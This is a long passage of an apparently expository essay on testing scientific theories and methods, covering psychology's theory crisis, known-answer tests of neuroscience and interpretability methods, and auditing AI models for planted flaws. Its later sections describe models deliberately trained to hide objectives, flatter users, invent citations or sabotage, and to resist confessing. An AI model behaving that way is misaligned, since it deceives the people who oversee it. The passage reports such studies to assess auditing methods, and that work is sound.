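Cornish engineers worked with many engines at once and changed them in small steps. A bad change usually meant a larger coal bill or a broken part. Duty also measured the performance of the whole engine, so an effect that an engineer had overlooked would still show up in the figures. Bridge engineers built a few large structures a decade, and a bridge that was still standing told them very little about how close it was to failing. Boilers were like bridges in this respect, even though engineers built thousands of them. (People who compare deep learning to the steam engine usually have the pumps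 in mind rather than the boilers.)

ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* records that after the 1940 collapse, engineers around the world checked their existing suspension bridges for dangerous oscillation. Wind-tunnel tests also became routine. In 2002 Scanlan wrote that he knew of many bridges that had moved in the wind since the collapse, but of no comparable disaster. The replacement bridge at Tacoma opened in 1950 with a truss 33 feet deep.

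## Psychology: many findings and little accumulation

Engineers learned what their theory of suspension bridges lacked because a bridge collapsed. When a psychological theory is wrong, there is usually no such clear failure. Researchers publish results for and against it, and after a decade or two they move on to something else. Psychologists have complained about this for at least fifty years, and they have probably examined their own lack of theory more thoroughly than researchers in any other field.

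### Theories that fade away

The best-known complaint is Meehl's *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), which argues that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as clinical, social and personality psychology, come and go "more as a function of baffled boredom than anything else". Meehl described researchers taking up a new theory with enthusiasm, applying it to many problems, getting inconsistent results, making excuses for the bad ones and losing interest. In the developed sciences, he observed, a theory usually either becomes part of established knowledge or is abandoned when facts contradict it.

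When Meehl was a student, around 1940, the journals were full of articles on "level of aspiration", meaning how much people expect or demand of themselves. Psychologists hoped it would explain everything from mental illness to politics. By the 1970s, some general textbooks did not list the phrase in the index. Nobody had refuted the idea, which probably has some truth to it, but nobody had built on it. "Risky shift", the claim that groups take bigger risks than individuals, was a popular topic in the 1960s. Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers on it in 1973 and concluded that psychologists still did not know how real groups and individuals compare in the risks they take.

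Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, think little has changed since then. They cite a 2014 handbook that lists 83 theories of behaviour change, and they assume that none of these has been either decisively refuted or universally accepted by psychologists.

Meehl attributed this partly to the subject itself. In ten minutes he thought of 20 features of human psychology that make it hard to study scientifically. For example, an event nobody recorded may change the course of a life, and whatever a person does affects how others treat him, which affects what he does next. But he also thought psychologists added to the difficulty by the way they tested their theories.

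### Predictions that are hard to fail

A theory in physics usually predicts a number, while a theory in soft psychology usually predicts only a direction, for example that anxious people will score higher than calm people on some test. The psychologist collects scores and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the answer is less than 5 per cent, the psychologist counts the prediction as a success.

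Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, pointed out that more precise measurement makes it harder for a wrong theory to pass in physics but easier in psychology. Physicists can detect smaller departures from the number a theory predicts, whereas psychologists who measure more precisely, or test more people, can count smaller differences in the predicted direction as successes.

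This does harm mainly because almost all psychological traits correlate with one another to some extent, which Meehl called the crud factor. Any trait depends on many genetic and environmental causes, and those causes are correlated too, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if two traits had no relation at all.

He illustrated it with a questionnaire that 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors completed in 1966. He and his colleague David Lykken compared 15 facts about the students, such as their father's occupation, birth order, religion and whether they liked school. All 105 pairs showed a statistically significant relationship. When they treated each hobby and school club as a separate item, they had 990 pairs, and 92 per cent were significant. Methodists were nearly twice as likely as Baptists to plan a career in conservation. On a personality questionnaire that the Mayo Clinic gave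 to about 25,000 people of each sex, men and women differed on 507 of the 550 items, including one about whether Lincoln was greater than Washington.

These differences are real, and each presumably has some explanation. But a researcher who matched theories to pairs of variables at random could claim many of the differences as confirmations.

Suppose that the true correlation between two traits is 0.05, so that one of them accounts for a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in the other. The usual test statistic is

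t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation and n the number of people. With 10,000 people, t is 0.05 × 99.99 / 0.9987, or about 5.0. A directional prediction needs only about 1.65 to pass, so almost any theory that predicts the right sign will pass, whether or not it has anything to do with the traits.

The table compares two bad theories. One predicts the sign of the correlation from a coin toss. The other wrongly predicts that the correlation is exactly 0.08, and fails if the data differ significantly from that value.

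| People tested | Expected t | Chance that the coin-toss theory passes | Chance that the 0.08 theory survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 7% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 24% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 50% | 15% |

Meehl assumed a typical correlation of 0.30 in his calculation, since the scales of common personality questionnaires often correlate at 0.35 or more. He used two groups of 37 people, about the average size in the journals he looked through. Under these assumptions, a theory with no truth in it passes its test about one time in three, whereas readers who see a 5 per cent threshold tend to think of one in twenty.

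The argument has limits. If an experimenter assigns people to two groups at random, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, so the crud factor doesn't apply. It does apply if the theory is about how the treatment's effect varies with people's traits, as many theories are. Meehl also admitted that nobody knew how large the crud factor was in any particular area.

Other features of soft psychology make good theories look bad. Meehl imagined a researcher with a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. The researcher tells some students they have failed an exam to make them anxious, asks them to make up stories about pictures, and scores the stories for signs of wanting company. But a top student may not believe the grade and get angry, a weak one may be used to failing, and the stories may not reveal a wish for company. If a test relies on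 four assumptions like these, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 41 per cent. Le Verrier could trust the telescopes, but in a test like this a false theory is only one of several likely reasons for a failed prediction.

Meehl concluded that counting successes and failures in the literature shows almost nothing about whether a theory is true, because some of these effects favour bad theories, others count against good ones, and nobody knows how large they are.

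He wanted psychologists to predict numbers or, if they couldn't, at least ranges, orderings or the shapes of curves. The 1978 article especially recommends estimating the same quantity in several ways and checking that the answers agree, as Benjamin Peirce did with the mass of Neptune. *When the Numbers Do Not Add Up* (2021) doubts that psychologists can do this with effect sizes, because those depend on the study's design. In an experiment on anger, for example, a harsher insult would presumably produce a larger effect. If the paper is right, psychologists have few numbers that could count against a theory as Mercury's 43 arc seconds counted against Newton's.

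### Genes for depression

The crud factor consists of real correlations that support the wrong theories. Research on genes for depression had a different problem, because most of the correlations it reported did not exist.

Studies of twins suggest that genes account for about 37 per cent of the variation in who becomes depressed. In the 1990s it was expensive to read more than a few genes, so researchers chose which ones to study based on what they believed about the biology. They thought depression involved the brain chemical serotonin, so an obvious candidate was a gene that controls how cells take serotonin back up. This gene has two common forms, one short and one long. Early studies linked the gene to depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results.

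Supporters of the idea had two main explanations. One was that the short form affects only people who have been through stressful events. Avshalom Caspi and his colleagues reported such an effect in 2003, and by 2018 more than 8,000 publications had cited their paper. The other was that researchers had picked the right genes but the wrong variants within them. Both explanations were reasonable and led to new predictions, and researchers published many positive results for each.

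In 2019 geneticists tested these ideas on far larger samples, of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They chose 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times each in connection with depression, and registered their main analyses in advance. Only one of the 16 most-studied variants passed even a lenient statistical threshold, and each copy of it changed the severity of symptoms by less than 2 per cent. None of the 16 detectably changed how strongly trauma or poverty affected people. One of the 18 genes, which affects dopamine, was linked to depression in one dataset but not in the other. As a group, the 18 were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

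Some defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. But in the same data, childhood abuse raised the odds of depression by about 65 per cent. The geneticists also calculated that they would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for earlier studies to detect, even if a coin toss had decided half of the diagnoses.

A review of 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 on the combined effects of genes and environments found that 96 per cent of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27 per cent of attempts to replicate one. The failed attempts had used larger samples than the successful ones. The median study had 345 participants, but a later search of the whole genome suggests that reliably detecting even the strongest single variant would take about 34,100, roughly a hundred times as many. Sceptics had noticed the problem by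 2003. Researchers had used their ideas about serotonin to choose which gene to study, but they could not derive from those ideas how large its effect should be, and so could not work out how many participants they needed.

The comparison with other genes is the easiest part of this test to copy. Like Meehl's theories drawn from a hat, it shows how well an arbitrary guess would have done. Candidate-gene researchers could have tried a small version in the 1990s by testing the same volunteers for a few genes that nobody suspected.

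### Why theories are hard to build

Eronen and Bringmann argue that the main trouble is psychology's subject matter, and give three reasons why good theories are rare. Their main example is ego depletion, the idea that people have a limited supply of self-control. Someone who has just resisted a plate of cookies should therefore give up sooner on a hard puzzle.

One reason is that psychologists have few robust phenomena for a theory to explain. Copernicus had to account for centuries of planetary observations that nobody seriously disputed, which ruled out nearly every theory he might have invented. In psychology, hundreds of studies seemed to support ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs low with use. But when many laboratories ran the same experiment together in 2016, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Psychologists who had spent the previous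 decade trying to explain ego depletion may have been studying an effect that doesn't exist.

Another is doubt about constructs, the concepts that psychological tests are supposed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is named after. Ego-depletion researchers never agreed on what self-control was. A common way to wear it down was to have people cross out letters according to complicated rules, but when a team checked this task in 2019, it found no evidence that the task affected self-control. Similarly, two people can both have a diagnosis of major depression without sharing a single symptom. Psychologists routinely report how consistent a test's scores are, which is easy to calculate, but they much less often report whether it measures the right thing. (Designers of tests for deception in AI models have the same difficulty.)

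The third reason is that mental causes are hard to isolate. To show that one thing causes another, a researcher has to change the first without changing something else that affects the second. Doctors can do this with a pill, but psychologists can change a person's thoughts and feelings only indirectly, through instructions or situations that tend to alter several of them at once. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed". Resisting the cookies may use up self-control, but it may also make people annoyed or less motivated, and any of these could make them give up on the puzzle.

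Eronen and Bringmann want psychologists to put more effort into finding and checking phenomena, which can be useful even when nobody can explain them. For example, people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and they tend to prefer familiar things. Both findings are solid, although the theories about them are much more controversial. Concepts can also improve, as they have in the study of memory. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus studied memory as if it were a single thing. Later researchers separated memory for events from memory for facts, and both from other kinds, and they are still revising the list.

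### A crisis, or no paradigm yet?

Proulx and Morey (2021), in *Beyond Statistical Ritual*, accept much of Meehl's complaint but differ on how psychology reached this state. They believe it once had broad theories that guided research, such as behaviourism, and that by the 1970s it was in a crisis typical of maturing sciences. They say that psychologists took refuge in statistical procedures that gave them a feeling of certainty, while researchers in other sciences tolerated the uncertainty and stayed with theory.

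Proulx and Morey also criticize recent reforms. After many well-known findings failed to replicate, psychologists began registering their hypotheses in advance and repeating old experiments on a large scale. Proulx and Morey compare these reforms to medieval scholasticism. They argue that nobody in a mature science needs to register a hypothesis, because the published theory already implies what should happen.

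The comparison seems unfair. Large tests planned in advance showed that ego depletion was doubtful and that the main candidate genes had little or nothing to do with depression, after years of smaller studies had settled neither question. Proulx and Morey acknowledge that big replications have reduced overconfidence, and they are right that a replication shows at most whether an effect occurs, not where else to expect it.

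Whether psychology is in crisis or pre-paradigmatic probably depends on the area. Proulx and Morey suggest that researchers who study how physical stimuli produce sensations may not recognise Meehl's description, and they count child development among the areas with strong theories. By contrast, after ten years of research on risky shift, Cartwright could not say how theorists should proceed, because it was unclear whether the effects had anything to do with risk. Electricians in the 1730s had a similar problem, as they disagreed about which effects a theory had to explain.

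Many reformers think that psychologists should write their theories as mathematical models. Eronen and Bringmann doubt that this would help much, since a model built from badly defined concepts is still badly defined. Oude Maatman, in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, argues that the basic problem is underdetermination. The same data fit several rival theories, and a failed prediction doesn't show whether the theory or an auxiliary assumption is wrong (the Duhem problem). He thinks formal models are neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this, and that adopting them uncritically could make things worse.

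He is probably right that equations are not a cure. Asaph Hall's adjustment to Newton's law of gravitation was wrong, but because it was exact, astronomers could check it against the moon's orbit and reject it. Psychologists could not do the same with "level of aspiration" because it was never defined that exactly.

### Forecasts without a theory

One way to test how much researchers understand is to ask them to forecast results. Psychologists have done this with megastudies, which *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines as large field experiments that test many treatments at once on the same outcome. Most studies test a single idea, so they show little about which of several ideas works best.

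In a megastudy that Katherine Milkman and her colleagues published in 2021, 30 scientists designed 54 programmes to encourage people to exercise, and they tested them on 61,293 participants, as *Megastudies* recounts. A small reward for coming back to the gym after a missed workout raised weekly visits by up to 27 per cent, according to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*. Milkman's team also asked outside judges to forecast the results, and the judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. (AI researchers have since tried something similar with a surprising result of their own.)

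The judges' failure suggests that nobody had a theory of exercise habits good enough to rank the programmes. It does not prove this, because the scientists had presumably entered only ideas they thought would work, and the differences between 54 plausible programmes may be too small for even a good theory to predict.

A large language model, an AI system trained on enormous amounts of text, can make such forecasts without being given a theory. Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in each condition. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled forecasts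 of human judges. It also did well on experiments that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended, so it cannot simply have memorized the results. On 606 effects from 15 megastudies, the correlations were lower but again comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4's forecasts could easily have failed, and on the whole they did well. This complicates the idea that successful risky predictions are a sign of good theory, because the forecasts did not come from stated assumptions that their success could support. Their success does show that the results of these experiments follow patterns that can be learned from what people have written. So psychology has more regularity than Meehl's account of fading theories might suggest.

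But the forecasts were better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. In a commentary on the research, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation could be perfect despite that error, because doubling every number leaves the order unchanged. The error might not matter to an official choosing between two vaccination messages, but it would matter to one deciding whether either message was worth paying for.

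Success on one kind of experiment also gives little indication of where the forecasts will fail. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested language models on two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. Without training on data from the trials, the models' predicted vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted effects varied erratically in size and direction. After training on pilot data, models could predict individual decisions in Sweden, where participants had answered questions about their attitudes to vaccination, but a simple statistical formula using the same answers did about as well. The models could therefore reproduce who got vaccinated without having learned how the intervention changed people's decisions.

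Better forecasts will not make doubtful constructs valid either. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) distinguishes forecasting from measurement. A forecast needs a future outcome that someone can eventually count, while a measurement needs something real to measure. A language model might predict exactly how people will answer a self-control questionnaire even if the questionnaire has nothing to do with self-control.

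Forecasts of this kind could still help test theories. Psychologists have usually had to guess how risky a prediction was, but they could now describe an experiment to a language model, or to a few hundred members of the public, without mentioning the theory, and ask what will happen. If the model or most of the people forecast the result correctly, the result is poor evidence for the theory.

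## A microprocessor, a dead salmon and random networks: testing methods where the answer is known

One way to check a method is to compare suspected genes with arbitrary ones, as the geneticists did for depression. Another is a known-answer test, in which researchers find or build a system whose workings, or lack of them, they already know, and run the method on it. For example, someone who buys a metal detector can bury a coin in a box of sand and see whether the detector beeps. She should also try it over a box with no metal, because a detector that beeps at everything would pass the first test. When neuroscientists and AI researchers ran known-answer tests, many standard methods did badly.

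### A chip that engineers understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. A good method should recover at least some of this organisation.

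Enthusiasts had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out the wiring of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip, record everything it did and damage any part of it, which nobody can do with a human brain. They treated the start of each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a different kind of behaviour.

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal cannot do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame:

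| Effect of disabling the transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game stopped | 1,565 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
| One game stopped | 186 |

(The numbers add up to 3,511, one too many, presumably because of a slip.) Each transistor does only a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers. A game fails if it happens to need that operation before the first frame, and there is little reason to expect the same pattern in other games. It would therefore be wrong to call any of the 186 a Donkey Kong transistor.

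The other methods gave results that looked surprisingly like results from real brains:

- Jonas and Kording sorted transistors by their connections and found several types, although the chip has only one physical type.
- Some transistors switched at a rate that depended on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as some neurons respond to light, but the ones they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness.
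- The average activity in different regions showed rhythms, which were by-products of the computation.
- A test of whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another found some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator on the registers.
- When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

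Some of these findings were true, but together they did not explain how the chip works in terms of instructions, registers and adders, partly because each game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Jonas and Kording also thought that a better theory would have been the most obvious help, since anyone who knew that the chip contained adders could have looked for them.

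One objection is that brains, unlike chips, are noisy, can often work around damage, and have hundreds of types of neuron. Jonas and Kording replied that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, predictable and completely open to experiment. Their reply is more convincing for some methods than for others. Disabling one transistor in the chip stopped all three games 44 per cent of the time, whereas brain damage often affects one ability and spares the rest. Removing parts may well therefore reveal more about a brain than about a chip.

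Jonas and Kording also left out some available methods, called their use of the others naive, and accepted that newer methods might do better. They simulated only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing. They had described in advance what a satisfying understanding of the chip would look like, but they judged for themselves how close the results came. So the study doesn't prove that these methods fail on brains, but it means that a neuroscientist who relies on one should be able to explain why it would work better on a brain than on a chip.

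### A salmon and an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) describes the best-known test on a system with nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to depend on the photographs.

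The neuroscientists had deliberately left out a correction that many published studies also omitted. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If there are 10,000 cubes and each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing by chance alone, about ten will pass even in a dead fish. The simplest correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the threshold for each cube would have to be 0.05/10,000, or one in 200,000.

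Méloux and colleagues did something similar with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They used a version with random weights (the numbers that training normally adjusts), so it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and, without a correction, found many patterns in its internal activity that correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activity, and it identified the reviewer's opinion more accurately than guessing would.

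The probe succeeds because a random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a sentence containing "wonderful" still produces different activity from one containing "awful". The probe can learn to use that difference by itself. Its accuracy therefore shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network has learned anything about opinions.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activity at some point, a list of numbers x, as

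x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where the d's are the items in a large learned dictionary and nearly all the z's are zero. Researchers hope that each item corresponds to a concept the network uses. To check, they give a language model passages in which an item is active, ask it to write a description, and then test how well a model with that description can tell where else the item will be active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of them. In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, though the gap was wider in small models. As a control, they replaced each word's representation with new random noise at each occurrence, and the scores fell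 to about chance.

Heap and colleagues found that the items sparse autoencoders identified in random networks tended to respond to a single word or a few words, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular words in the later layers. The usual score did not reflect this difference because "active on the word *Tuesday*" is an easy description to get right. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence against the score, and against relying on it alone. Heap and colleagues did not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing real.

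In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used both kinds of known-answer test. First they made artificial data from 3,200 known items, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the items, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the data fairly well even when most of the parts it has learned are wrong.

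Then they used activity from real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at, or close to, its random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did about as well at editing facts in the model. But one of these versions could still have learned a good deal. Its dictionary items only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting directions, so each could also reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its start. For comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, as in one of the models they used, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version's high score is therefore weaker evidence against autoencoders than a high score for a completely fixed dictionary would be.

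### How to compare a network with random copies

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a procedure that works for many methods:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Run the method on the trained network and record its score.
3. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture but random weights.
4. Run the whole method on each copy, including any training or selection of results.
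5. Count the copies that score at least as well as the trained network. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

They applied this test to BERT, using 100 random copies and 1,000 sentences. Probes for positive and negative opinions did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but the test couldn't distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. BERT may still learn something about opinions, since the trained network seemed to do better than the copies in the later layers and a larger test might have detected the difference. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on the trained network than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

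The result depends on which parts of the model one randomises. In another experiment, they tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's response to their names. They kept the model's learned representations of individual words and randomised only the layers that process them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, so the trained layers had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

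### When two explanations fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on chance, for example on the choice of data or on a missing correction for many tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
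- **A mismatch with the claim.** The researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by reporting that a probe can read a concept as evidence that the network uses it.

The salmon result came from estimation error, so a stricter threshold removed it. The random BERT result came from both estimation error and a mismatch, and comparison with random copies deals with much of the mismatch. Neither remedy helps with non-identifiability, which they consider the deepest problem.

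Their example is a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher switches off B, finds that the output is still always correct, and concludes that the network works through A. A colleague switches off A, gets the same result, and concludes that it works through B. Both explanations predict the normal output perfectly and are equally simple, so neither collecting more data nor preferring the simpler explanation will help to choose between them.

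Another kind of experiment can settle it. The researcher can force one part to 1 while the input is 0:

| Experiment | "Only A" predicts | "Only B" predicts | "Both" predicts | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, B forced to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The electricians who argued over whether electricity was one fluid or two had no such experiment, but people who study neural networks can set any part of a network to any value. However, a large network may have many overlapping routes, some active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations. Until someone finds those interventions, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit.

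### Planting a flaw and looking for it

For alignment, the most useful test would be whether a method can find hidden objectives and bad habits, and researchers can create models that have them. One team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and another team, or an AI agent, tries to discover it. Researchers call the flawed model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

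In a 2025 test, three of four teams of human investigators found a hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). AI agents can repeat the exercise many more times. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built an agent that questions a model in hundreds of conversations at once. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

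Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger and harder test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

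Interpretability tools helped the agent with some models but not others. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse, partly because misleading output distracted it from questions that would have worked. The agent did worst on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger training, succeeding 22.2 per cent of the time across all tools.

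These rates don't measure false alarms, because an agent that has to make ten guesses will make ten about a harmless model too. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but five models is a very small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

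The planted flaw also has to be present. *AuditBench* reports that all its main models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did. But when *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from the collection, only 7 met criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. If an investigator finds nothing in a model that fails this check, the flaw may not have been planted properly.

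### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

A publisher can estimate how many errors remain in a manuscript by planting 10 more before sending it to a proofreader. If the proofreader finds 7 of the 10, along with 14 genuine errors, the manuscript probably had about 14/0.7 = 20 genuine errors, so 6 remain. But this assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the proofreader is only half as likely to find a genuine error, there were about 14/0.35 = 40, and 26 remain. The publisher can't tell which estimate is right from the proofreader's score on the planted errors.

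There is good evidence that flaws planted in AI models can be unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), studied 33 models given further training on a narrow subject. They recorded each model's internal activity on the first few words of random web pages, subtracted the original model's activity, and translated the average difference into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web pages had nothing to do with finance. An agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model. A flaw that arose gradually during ordinary training on many subjects might not leave such clear traces.

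How hard a flaw is to detect also depends heavily on how it was introduced. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used several training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One interpretability tool identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3 per cent in models that had learned it by copying another model's answers. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing unrelated material into the training data made flaws harder to detect, but Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the same tool, mixing lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

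So a method that finds planted flaws may miss natural ones, but one that fails on planted flaws can perhaps be ruled out. In *Pando* (2026), Zhong and colleagues test methods on models that follow simple hidden rules, for example about whether to buy a car. They argue that methods which struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to cope with a real audit.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that planting the rule had damaged them. The models were worse at ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning no longer looked like the original model's. They then planted the same rules again with a gentler training method. The logit lens, a common interpretability tool, tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Some of the tool's earlier failures may therefore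 have been due to the damage, though the correlation does not prove this. If so, planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones as well as easier.

Planted flaws have another limitation that better training can't remove. Someone had to think of each one and describe it well enough for a judge to recognise a correct guess. A natural flaw may be one that nobody has thought of, and an investigator can't know when the search is complete. Anthropic's agent noticed at least one strange behaviour that nobody had planted, the tendency of some Claude models to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. This is better evidence that the agent can find natural behaviours than its success with planted ones, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

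## Alignment and interpretability: is a theory missing, and is one needed?

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model and then look for it have to assume that natural flaws resemble planted ones. To check this, they would need a theory of how training produces a model's behaviour. Alignment researchers disagree about whether they have anything like such a theory, will get one soon, or need one.

### Values without a definition

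According to *Disagreements about alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people in the community often call alignment pre-paradigmatic. In complexity theory, which studies how hard computational problems are, readers can usually tell what a new paper adds from its result alone. In alignment, knowing who wrote the paper often helps more, because the schools of thought start from different ideas of what future AI will be like and what it would mean for it to behave well. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) makes this complaint in its title. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), which examined research on language technology, found that claims about alignment are hard to compare because researchers often don't specify what they are aligning a system with, or for whom.

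The most detailed evidence concerns "value alignment". In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four influential papers on training models with human feedback, collected 576 papers that cited them, and kept the 94 that dealt with value alignment more than superficially. They judged that 79 per cent of these neither defined nor described what they meant by values. In 82 per cent, preferences stood in for values, typically by having a person or another AI model pick the better of two answers.

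These figures are less reliable than they look. Pairs of annotators agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, but two people labelling papers at random in the reported proportions would agree about 67 per cent of the time (0.79² + 0.21²). The search also began with papers about learning from preferences, so preferences were bound to appear often in the results. Some researchers also leave values undefined on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote one team that hoped to align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling what human values are. That seems reasonable, since people can want an AI to leave the power grid alone without having a theory of the good life. But a team with that aim and a team that wants a chatbot to respect many cultures can both report progress on "alignment" even if neither result bears on the other,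 just as the electricians of the 1730s could each succeed by their own school's standard.

### A paradigm borrowed from neuroscience

*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations, took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from older work on artificial neural networks. The borrowed concepts include the idea that networks represent things, and that one representation can spread over many neurons. The borrowed methods include finding the inputs that excite a neuron most and disabling part of the network to see what changes. The fields have also reported similar findings. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a brain cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 AI researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

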